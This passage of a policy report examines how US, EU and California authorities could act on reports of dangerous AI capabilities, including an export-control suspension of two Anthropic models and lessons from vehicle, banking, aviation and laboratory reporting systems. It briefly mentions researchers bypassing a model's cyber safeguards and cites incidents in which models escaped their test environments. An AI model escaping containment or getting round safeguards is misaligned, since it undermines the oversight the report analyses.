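CAISI cannot order a developer to do anything, but government officials can make requests. OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited access to a small group of vetted partners, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. In late June, Sam Altman said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked the government picking the customers. By then, the Commerce Department had shown that it could act against a company without first making a request.

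On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, to the public, and Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. On 12 June the department ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the suspension took only hours. The department allowed some American organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

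National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. The department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation.

Several bodies had a documented part in the suspension:

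- Researchers at Amazon found a way to bypass Fable 5's cyber safeguards, and their report reached the government.
- Reviewers at the National Security Agency also raised concerns, according to the trade site Cyber Security News (2026).
- The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the letter, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed.
- CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

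These accounts mention no health agency, as expected in a dispute about hacking. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments did not have to approve such a letter. According to S&P Global (2026), when members asked whether the Bureau had done its own analysis, he said assessing models was CAISI's job. He also warned that the Bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit companies' models if they did not follow the voluntary process in the president's June executive order.

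It is hard to tell whether the order was justified. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the bypass could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that every other model it tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same attack demonstration. The government has not published its assessment.

The legal basis is also disputed. The order rested partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, but it covered nearly all foreigners. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that letting someone question a chatbot counts as exporting it, because the user never sees the model's weights or code. In 2016 the Bureau said that potential access to a technology was not a release of it. Rozenshtein, a law professor, finds the authority more plausible, since some of a model's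 answers might be controlled technology. But he notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, because existing law had not traditionally covered it.

A biological case might fit the law better, because Just Security points out that Commerce can privately require a licence for any activity it finds may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department would still have to show that using a model remotely is an export. Export controls also leave a gap in defences against a biological attack, because they restrict foreigners and the attacker might be American. The June order stopped Americans from using Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. A company that verified its customers' nationality could obey a similar order and still serve an American who wanted to grow a virus.

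The government does not appear to have used emergency economic powers on an AI model. The main statute for such powers bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a chatbot's answers, so this route is even less legally secure, according to Harvard Law Review.

The episode did produce a new reporting commitment. In the letter that ended the controls, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to tell the government about "any malicious activity". The department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if the company broke its commitments, according to iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models*. On its face, the reporting commitment covers a customer who seeks help with a pathogen. No statute obliges Anthropic to report such a request before someone is hurt. But the commitment binds only one company, and a later secretary could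 interpret the letter differently.

### What police, suppliers and health agencies can do

Officials can also make an attack harder to carry out, or less deadly, without doing anything to the model. None of the three recipients controls these responses, each of which depends on particular facts. The speeds below are rough estimates for a well-prepared agency.

| Response | Who can take it | Speed | Facts needed |
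|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate a suspect | FBI; national police forces in the EU | Hours | Name or account, conversations, location |
| Stop an order for synthetic DNA | The supplier, after a warning from the FBI or a health agency | A day or two | Customer or genetic sequence |
| Look for unusual illness | CDC with state and county health departments; ECDC with national authorities | Days with existing data; weeks or longer for a new laboratory test | Pathogen and likely symptoms |
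| Use stockpiled medicines | US health department; EU member states, with help from HERA | Hours to days | Pathogen and any drug resistance |
| Develop a new vaccine or drug | The same bodies, working with manufacturers | Months to years | Pathogen and how it has been altered |

An investigation is the fastest response, and it can begin before an attack. Federal law makes it a crime to develop or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, or to try to, so the FBI can act while a suspect is still buying equipment. Each FBI field office has a coordinator for weapons of mass destruction.

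DNA suppliers could block an attacker who needs to order a virus's genetic material. Many already check customers and sequences, and US health department guidance advises them to call the FBI about an order they cannot explain. An alert is useful to suppliers if it contains a name or a sequence. An alert that a chatbot has become good at virology would give them little information, although it might lead them to examine small orders from new customers more closely.

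Health agencies can search emergency-room records for a particular pattern of symptoms within days. These searches work only after people fall ill, so they can help limit an outbreak but not prevent it. A new vaccine takes much longer. American regulators authorised the first coronavirus vaccine in December 2020, 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and that was unusually fast.

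A report of strong novice uplift might contain none of the facts in the table's last column. There would be no suspect, no order to block and perhaps no single pathogen, because general laboratory skill would help with many pathogens. Officials could use the finding to argue for bigger stockpiles and better detection, but these take years to build. Changing the model would do more in the short term, and only the developer can do that immediately.

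### One finding in three systems

In a hypothetical case, a large American developer has signed the EU Code and has a testing agreement with CAISI. In a laboratory trial, 30 of 100 novices complete the main steps of making a harmless virus with its new model, compared with 8 of 100 without it. The success rate is 3.75 times as high with the model, with a 95% interval from about 1.8 to 7.8, so chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large. The company plans to release the model four weeks later with safeguards it considers adequate.

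The dates below assume that the law stays as it was in November 2026 and that everyone works quickly. The dates for CAISI's tests and for the AI Office's questions and evaluation are guesses.

| Date (2027) | System | What happens | Where it stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Developer | The safety team receives the trial results | The company could delay the release today |
| 3 February | Commerce | The company chooses to tell CAISI, which already has the model | No law required this step |
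| 16 February | California | A 15-day deadline would expire if this were a critical safety incident | **Stalls:** nobody has been harmed, so the company files nothing |
| 17 February | Commerce | CAISI's own tests support the finding | **Stalls:** CAISI can only ask for a delay; an order needs the commerce secretary |
| 1 March | California and EU | The company releases the model, publishes a transparency report and sends Brussels an interim Model Report | California may see only a redacted summary |
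| 22 March | EU | Last day for the full Model Report | Europeans have used the model for three weeks |
| 31 March | California | An internal-use summary may mention the trial | **Stalls:** Cal OES has no power over the model |
| 5 April | EU | The AI Office demands the raw data, and the company has two weeks to reply | A generalist may not know what to ask for |
| 31 May | EU | The Office finishes its own evaluation and proposes stronger safeguards | The company has ten working days to respond |
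| 14 June | EU | The Commission can order the safeguards | The order comes 15 weeks after release |

Commerce learns of the finding almost four weeks before the release, early enough to prevent harm. The June precedent shows that an order could take effect within hours. But the secretary would have to decide that a biological test result justified an order, and the department's lawyers would have to explain why export law applied. If the company had stopped cooperating with CAISI in January, Commerce might have learned of the trial from the transparency report.

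The EU's process does not depend on the company's goodwill, but it is slow. A developer that released models as fast as Anthropic did in the summer of 2026 could replace the model before the Commission ruled on it. Each successor would need its own Model Report, and the Office could go through the same argument again.

The Commission could act faster by treating the full report as urgent and requesting a withdrawal in late March. Its staff would then have to be confident in their own reading of a trial they had not run, within days of receiving the report. The rules do not require anyone in the three systems to call a health agency on any of these dates.

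### California's proposed shutdown power

If legislators accept the November recommendations of California's Government Operations Agency, officials could order a company to halt a model immediately. *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, a UA.News article relaying the Anadolu news agency, reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk of losing control of the model. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The company could challenge the order in court, but it would stay in force unless a judge suspended it.

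The company would have the first responsibility to contain the danger. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state's power would apply when companies refuse to act. Companies would also have to prove in advance that they could shut a model down. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, companies would draw up plans with cloud providers, and independent experts would test those plans regularly. The plans would include stopping training, disabling AI agents and restricting access.

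Supporters of a state law can point to the dozens of incidents in which models escaped their test environments, and the Governor of California argues that the federal government has left regulation to the companies. The June export order also strengthens their case, because it shows that government can already switch off a model through a private letter with a disputed legal basis. A state law with a stated standard, a time limit and a judge would be fairer to companies and easier for the public to check. Anthropic said during the June dispute that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided the process was "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts".

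A strong objection is that the state cannot yet judge those technical facts for a biological risk. An official who could not read an uplift trial might shut down a model that millions of people use because of one alarming but misleading percentage, or leave a dangerous model running because its developer reported "no significant uplift". Letting the company appeal does not solve this, since a judge would also rely on experts, and the company could probably hire more of them.

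An agency's lack of expertise is a reason to give it expert advice along with emergency powers, rather than to withhold the powers. Many officials with such powers rely on specialists, such as a mayor who orders an evacuation on a geologist's advice. The recommendations would provide some of this expertise. Licensed verification organisations would test models continually and give state regulators their unredacted findings, and California could assign the testers itself instead of letting companies hire them. Legislators could also require a written opinion from a qualified microbiologist for any order based on biological risk to last more than a few days. Under the proposal, Cal OES would investigate after each shutdown, but it would need that expertise before the shutdown.

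A separate body could also hold the power. A proposed ballot measure, summarised by California's Legislative Analyst's Office, would create an AI commission that could issue emergency orders, carry out audits and certify evaluators. Industry fees would fund it. A commission could hire scientists specifically for this work, though it would take time to set up and would recruit from the same small group as everyone else.

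Even a well-informed official might find the power poorly suited to biological risks. The trial in the timeline reveals a dangerous ability, but no known person is about to use it, so the threat may not count as "imminent". The power would fit if police found someone using a model to prepare an attack and the company refused to cut off access, but closing that one account might then be enough, and the "least restrictive" rule would favour that rather than a shutdown. A shutdown also could not take back instructions the model had already given.

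Other objections concern the reach of the order. *Newsom signed an executive order to look into possible AI regulations* (Kay, 2026) reports doubts that a kill switch is technically feasible. According to Al Bayan, the state concedes in its own document that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable. California Political Review argues that an order affecting a model sold nationwide would violate the US Constitution by burdening interstate commerce too heavily. It also mentions a Justice Department task force set up to sue states over AI laws, so litigation is likely whether or not the constitutional argument is sound.

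California's legislature can take up new bills when it returns on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra says he will work quickly with it to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". The recommendations also include cutting the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours. In the timeline above, neither change would have alerted the state to the trial unless legislators had also widened the definition of an incident.

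## Whether filings go unread: evidence from older reporting systems

The Commission or the Commerce Department can act against a dangerous model only after someone has read and understood the report about it. The AI reporting laws are too new, and the recipients have disclosed too little, to show how often that will happen. Other reporting systems have existed for decades, and government auditors have examined some of them in detail.

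### Vehicle defects

In 2000, after a series of deaths involving faulty tires on Ford Explorers, Congress required carmakers to send early warnings of possible defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls. Every quarter, manufacturers report how many complaints and warranty claims they have received, along with each claim that a vehicle killed or injured someone. They also send field reports, which describe particular failures.

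The system failed in the case of General Motors' ignition switch. A knock from the driver's knee could turn the key while the car was moving, shutting off the engine and disabling the air bags. According to a 2015 audit by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General, *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts To Identify and Investigate Vehicle*, NHTSA had data on the defect as early as 2003, but GM did not recall the cars until 2014. By June 2015, GM's compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths. The Regulatory Review's *Reforming Automobile Defects Investigations* puts the toll at 124 or more.

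NHTSA had few people to read the reports it received. It told the auditors that eight screeners, four early-warning analysts and 16 investigators had received more than 1.6 million records in a decade. One employee did the initial sorting of consumer complaints, about 330 a day in 2014. He spent roughly half the day on other work, which left about 44 seconds for each complaint, and he set aside nine out of ten.

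In 2012 and 2013, GM sent NHTSA 13 field reports that may have concerned the switch, and staff reviewed only one of them before the recall. GM had begun to use a newer Word format that NHTSA's filtering software could not open, and nobody noticed the problem until after the recall.

But NHTSA employees did read the best evidence. In 2007 two of them reviewed the file on a fatal crash in Wisconsin. It included a state trooper's report that the ignition switch appeared to have been in the "accessory" position, which kept the air bags from deploying. The trooper had also found five complaints about similar switches on NHTSA's website. Neither employee recorded the connection between the switch and the air bags. One of them, an air bag investigator, noted the switch's position but attributed the air bags' failure to deploy to the long delay between the first and final impacts. NHTSA's crash investigators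 also suggested the switch as a possible cause and sent their report to the defects office, which did not review it.

Later that year a panel decided not to investigate the air bags, partly because its members misunderstood when air bags should deploy. The panel asked for someone to monitor the problem, but the screener with that task left in 2008 and nobody took it over. Three screeners who worked on air bags had no training in them.

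The reports were unreliable. NHTSA had never used its power to inspect manufacturers' records, and the director of its defects office said it relied on the "honor system". Staff told the auditors that some companies wrote "strange odor" to avoid the word "fire". In 2014, one manufacturer admitted that it had left out about 1,700 death and injury claims. GM filed descriptions of the same fault under "engine", "electrical" and "steering", so a search in one category would have missed those in the others.

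NHTSA accepted all 17 of the auditors' recommendations, but improvement was slow. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2016) found that the defects office had written a training plan for investigators but not carried it out. The office's staff grew from 54 in 2016 to 88 in 2021, according to the Inspector General's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process for Safety* (2023). It still opened about as many investigations as before, and 33 of the 35 that the auditors sampled missed their time targets. Preliminary evaluations from 2018 and 2019, which had a target of 120 days, had been open for 617 days on average. The number of investigations understates what NHTSA achieves, because manufacturers often recall vehicles after informal discussions with its staff. In 2019, NHTSA oversaw 966 recalls and opened only 88 investigations.

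### Suspicious payments

American banks must tell the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, about transactions that may involve a crime. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the bureau received 4.8 million of these suspicious activity reports that year and gave law enforcement and other customers about 540 analytical reports. FinCEN puts the filings in a database that 464 agencies can search directly, and does not try to have someone read every one. Some federal agencies also search the data through their own systems. Together, these agencies ran more than 63.9 million searches that year.

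There is no official figure for the share of suspicious activity reports that anyone uses. Sources told BuzzFeed News, which investigated a large leak of the reports, that most are never read. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a banking lobby group, found that among member banks that kept count, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of the reports filed in 2017. Banks would like to file fewer reports, so the group has an interest in a low number. Investigators can also use a report without contacting the bank, which would make the true share higher.

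The best official data are about a different report, the one banks routinely file on cash transactions of more than $10,000. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that law enforcement had used FinCEN's search portal to access about 5.4% of the 167 million cash reports from fiscal years 2014 to 2023. This figure is weak evidence about suspicious activity reports, since most large cash transactions are lawful. Access is also a poor measure of reading, because a user can download 5,000 reports at once and read none of them, or see the important details on a results page without opening a report.

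According to GAO, agencies used the portal more than 450,000 times a year from 2019 to 2022 to open suspicious activity reports about "structuring", in which customers split up cash deposits to stay below the reporting threshold. Banks reported more than 900,000 cases of structuring a year. Investigators may open the same report repeatedly, so we can't calculate the share of reports they opened from these figures, but the figures suggest much heavier use than the banks' 4%.

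A report that has gone unread for years can become valuable when its subject becomes a suspect. In fiscal 2025, 11.7% of new criminal investigations at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) began with a filing from FinCEN's database, usually a suspicious activity report. The FBI linked 15.1% of its active international terrorism investigations to suspicious activity or cash reports. The IRS also takes part in review teams across 94 federal court districts. These teams meet regularly to pick out promising reports and assign them to an agency. Law enforcement agencies seem to value even the reports they have not read. When the industry proposed higher reporting thresholds, they told GAO that they were concerned about losing reports.

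The system's usefulness is uncertain. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that agencies usually do not track which reports were useful, so FinCEN cannot tell banks what to improve. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) found no complete government-wide data on the results of investigations, and response rates of only 2% to 10% in FinCEN's surveys of users. In the latest survey, 91% of respondents called the data valuable, but FinCEN warns that a low response rate may limit what the survey can show.

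FinCEN handles urgent cases separately. Its Rapid Response Program helps victims of online fraud by contacting partner agencies in the countries where the money went. In fiscal 2025 it made 392 referrals, and its partners froze about half of the $363 million victims had reported stolen. These cases are unusually easy to act on because the victim knows how much is missing and which account received it. A report of suspected AI misuse might include similarly specific facts, such as an account and a location, that a recipient who was expecting the report could act on.

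### A biosurveillance center without its own data

The National Biosurveillance Integration Center, part of the Department of Homeland Security, received too little data. Congress gave it a legal basis in 2007 so that it could combine information on human, animal and plant health and detect outbreaks early. The center needed other agencies to supply data and lend it analysts, but the law required them only to make their best efforts.

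Federal auditors found in 2009 that the center was short of data and staff. In 2015 they found that agencies still shared little of their raw data with it, and some partners said they learned nothing new from its reports. One reason for the limited sharing was that privacy laws restrict what agencies can do with health records. Some agencies also doubted that outsiders would interpret unfinished data correctly.

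The center does not collect a fixed set of mandatory filings, so there is no count of reports it failed to read. Its history is mainly a warning for the proposed federal clearing point for AI reports, which would depend on other agencies in the same way. It is unclear whether the center survived the recent break-up of the department's biological threat teams.

### Aviation and laboratory accidents

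In the autumn of 1974 a United Airlines crew flying into Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood an approach clearance and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 so that safety warnings from one airline reach others. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report hazards and their own mistakes in confidence. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for the system but does not run it, because few pilots would report their mistakes to the agency that can suspend their licence. The FAA also generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days.

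NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. At least two analysts, typically experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen each report within days. They can call the person who sent it before removing identifying details. If they find an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA and others who can fix it, such as an airport or an aircraft manufacturer. The analysts cannot order anyone to act, and nobody can count the crashes they have prevented. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports does not show how common a hazard is.

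The Federal Select Agent Program is a closer comparison for reporting on AI biological risks. The CDC and the Agriculture Department use it to regulate more than 200 laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as Ebola virus and the bacteria that cause anthrax. A laboratory that loses one of these agents, or may have exposed a worker to it, must notify the program immediately and send a detailed form within a week. The program received around 200 reports of releases a year in the late 2010s, mostly possible exposures inside laboratories. Its staff know the organisms and can inspect laboratories without warning and suspend their work.

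The CDC has used these powers. In 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial infection, in the laboratory, and the university did not report it. A watchdog group uncovered the case the following year through a public records request. The CDC then inspected the university and suspended its research on these agents, and the university later paid $1 million.

The program has also missed serious problems. In 2015 a private laboratory discovered that an Army facility in Utah had been shipping live anthrax for more than a decade. The Army had not reported these shipments because it believed it had sterilised the samples. The program also has a conflict of interest, since its two parent agencies run some of the laboratories it inspects.

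### What the better systems have in common

| System | Reports | Readers | Power over those who report |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's defects office | 1.6 million records in a decade | 28 screeners, analysts and investigators | Can order recalls |
| FinCEN | 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025 | Investigators at 464 agencies, mostly through searches | Can fine banks |
| National Biosurveillance Integration Center | Data from other agencies, often withheld | A small staff, partly on loan | None |
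| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Around 100,000 a year | Experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics | None |
| Federal Select Agent Program | Around 200 releases a year in the late 2010s | Specialists and inspectors | Can suspend a laboratory's work |

Neither volume alone nor legal power explains the difference. NASA's analysts handle more reports in a year than the nearly 78,000 complaints NHTSA received in 2014, and they have no authority over anyone. NHTSA could order recalls but still missed the ignition switch defect for a decade.

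In both of the better systems, the people who read the reports know the work described in them. A former airline captain can tell from a short account how close a crew came to disaster. At NHTSA, two people read a correct explanation of the air bag failure and did not recognise it as correct. One of them was an air bag investigator, so job titles are a poor guide to this kind of knowledge.

In the better systems, the people who read reports can also follow up with the source. NASA's analysts can call the pilot, and CDC inspectors can visit the laboratory. NHTSA's screeners rarely demanded information from manufacturers before an investigation began, and three of them did not know that their division could do so.

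Someone also has to be responsible for acting on a report. NASA sends its alerts to a named organisation that can fix the hazard, and a select agent inspector can act directly. At NHTSA, no one took over monitoring the GM air bags after the employee doing it resigned.

FinCEN's system fits neither group. Most people who read its reports start with a suspect and search for reports about them, so the system can be useful even if a large share of the reports is never read. The comparison is also a little biased against the systems that failed, because scandals draw auditors' attention. NASA's system might look worse if an inspector general had examined a decade of its files after a crash.

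### How far the lessons apply to AI filings

AI filings are unlikely to pile up. Cal OES might receive 60 internal-use summaries in a year, about as many documents as NHTSA's screener sorted in 45 minutes. A similar number of Model Reports would be a lot of work for the AI Office because each is long, but its staff could at least open them all.

The Wisconsin crash file is a more worrying precedent, because an official could read a whole filing and still miss the one paragraph that matters. NASA can recruit from thousands of retired pilots, but few people understand both virology and language model testing.

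Having few filings also makes it harder to learn from patterns. NASA's analysts can notice when crews keep misreading the same chart. But with 60 summaries a year, written to different standards about different models, even a skilled reader would see few repeated events. Recipients would have to judge each filing on its own evidence, as the select agent program does with a laboratory accident.

A detective can find an unread bank report later by searching FinCEN's database for a suspect, but would not find an unread capability assessment that way, because such assessments name no suspect. For reports of misuse, however, a searchable record of banned accounts could help a company or the police recognise someone who returns under a new name, as the operator of the platform in Anthropic's chikungunya case did. Law enforcement agencies can also ask banks, through FinCEN, whether they have dealt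 with a named suspect. In fiscal 2025 they asked about 6,883 people and companies and received 64,259 positive responses. SB 53 does not set up a similar system for AI developers.

NASA's way of encouraging honest reports would only partly work for AI developers. California and the EU give developers some protection when they report, but nothing like the FAA's waiver of penalties, which would be harder to justify for a large company than for an individual pilot. NASA can also publish thousands of anonymous reports for others to learn from. AI reports would be harder to publish this way, because there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which company was involved, and because the biological details might be dangerous.

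The select agent program is the best model for expertise, but its inspectors have advantages that an AI office would lack. They work from a list of organisms and established rules for containing them, whereas nobody has agreed how much biological help from an AI model is too much. Their powers also cover registered laboratories, whereas if a report showed that a chatbot could guide a novice, the people of most concern would be working outside those laboratories. The anthrax shipments also show a limit of expertise, since even an excellent reader cannot find a danger in a report if the developer's tests missed it.

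*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, recommends reporting systems for harm from AI partly because existing regulators could act on what they learn. It adds that reviewing those regulators' powers could reveal gaps. Relying on existing regulators works well when AI causes a familiar kind of harm, such as an injury from a faulty medical device. A dangerous biological capability that nobody has used yet is one of the gaps, since health agencies are responsible for laboratories, drugs and outbreaks rather than language models.

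### The case for an unread report

A duty to report could do some good even if no official ever opened the filings. To write one, a company has to assess the risk, and a manager who might have preferred not to know the answer has to sign off on it. Lying in the filing carries legal risk. If an attack happens later, investigators can use the filing to establish what the company knew and when.

Banking offers some evidence that reporting duties create work inside companies. The banks in the Bank Policy Institute survey employed more than 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion to comply with the rules on money laundering and sanctions. In 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts, or 25 for every suspicious activity report they filed. Officials told GAO that cash reporting also affects criminals, because those who split up their deposits to avoid a report are easier to catch in other ways.

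But companies can stop doing the internal work behind their filings when nobody checks. One maker of recreational vehicles failed to send NHTSA its early-warning data for about ten years and later blamed internal miscommunication and a software fault. NHTSA discovered the problem in 2004 but did nothing until 2014. The leading AI developers would probably test their models for biological risk without a law, since several did so before SB 53. The legal duty matters more for newcomers and companies in a hurry, and an inattentive agency would also do the most damage in those cases.

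Lying to a regulator can be expensive. Toyota forfeited $1.2 billion for intentionally concealing information about defects from NHTSA, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General. GM agreed in 2015 to forfeit $900 million in a criminal case over a defective ignition switch. Both cases followed crashes, and lawyers for the family of a woman who died in a Chevrolet Cobalt helped to expose GM's defect. A misleading account of a virology test involves no crash for lawyers to investigate, so the recipient may be the only outsider with a chance to catch it. SB 53's penalties are also far smaller than these forfeitures.

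The value of the record is the best supported of the three benefits. The auditors in the GM case used NHTSA's files to reconstruct more than a decade of missed warnings, almost month by month. After a biological attack, a similar record could show whether the developer had hidden a result or an official had ignored it.

Such a record helps only after something has gone wrong, so it is less useful in biology than in road safety. Defective cars kill people over many years, so even a late recall saves some drivers. An engineered virus could cause most of its harm in a single outbreak. The record would help a government prevent the next attack, but by then the loss might be enormous.

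### Accountability without response

Critics of reporting laws fear that unread filings do too little good and also cause harm. Legislators and the public may assume experts are watching. The company that filed can claim it warned the government, and the government may later have to explain why it did nothing.

False assurance is plausible but difficult to prove. For more than a decade, drivers had an early-warning system that worked much less well than the law suggested. There is no direct evidence that anyone drove a dangerous car, or that Congress put off a reform, because of it. FinCEN's survey shows how false assurance could arise, since a legislator who saw only the 91% approval figure would think the government knew far more about the system's usefulness than it does. California's first annual report could also give false assurance if it records no critical safety incidents.

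Banking provides the best evidence on whether filing a report shields the filer from blame. As BuzzFeed News reported, a bank can flag a suspicious transaction, process it anyway and keep the fee. Federal law protects the bank from civil liability for making the report, according to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual for bank examiners. The bank must still meet its other duties, and FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal 2025, including one against TD Bank. An AI company whose model contributed to an attack could say that Cal OES had its summary and raised no objection. That would be a weak legal defence, because the office has no power to approve or reject a model, but it might persuade the public.

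A government that ignores a warning faces mainly political consequences, because American law generally shields agencies from lawsuits over policy judgements such as whether to open an investigation. After the GM recall, NHTSA faced congressional hearings and a critical audit, and its defects office then grew by more than half. Exposure did some good, but the agency's investigations were still late years afterwards. Officials who fear blame may also prefer to receive less information or write less down. The auditors did not accuse NHTSA of this, but in 2013 it decided not to pursue 32 proposed investigations of cars and light trucks, and it documented no reason for 18 of those decisions. Outsiders who knew the agency had been warned could not find out why it had not acted in those cases.

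In the ignition switch case, GM eventually paid and auditors assigned responsibility, but NHTSA had not acted on the warnings in time to protect the people who died. FinCEN is a less clear example of accountability without response, because thousands of investigators use its reports even though nobody reads them all. For AI capability assessments, the greater danger is that somebody will read a filing, fail to understand it and put it away.

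Recipients could reduce that danger by recording, for each capability assessment, who read it, whether that person had relevant biological training, what they concluded and whom they told. With a few dozen filings a year, this would take little time. A legislator or auditor could then see, before an attack, that no virologist had read a report, although the record would not give a cybersecurity analyst the expertise to evaluate it.
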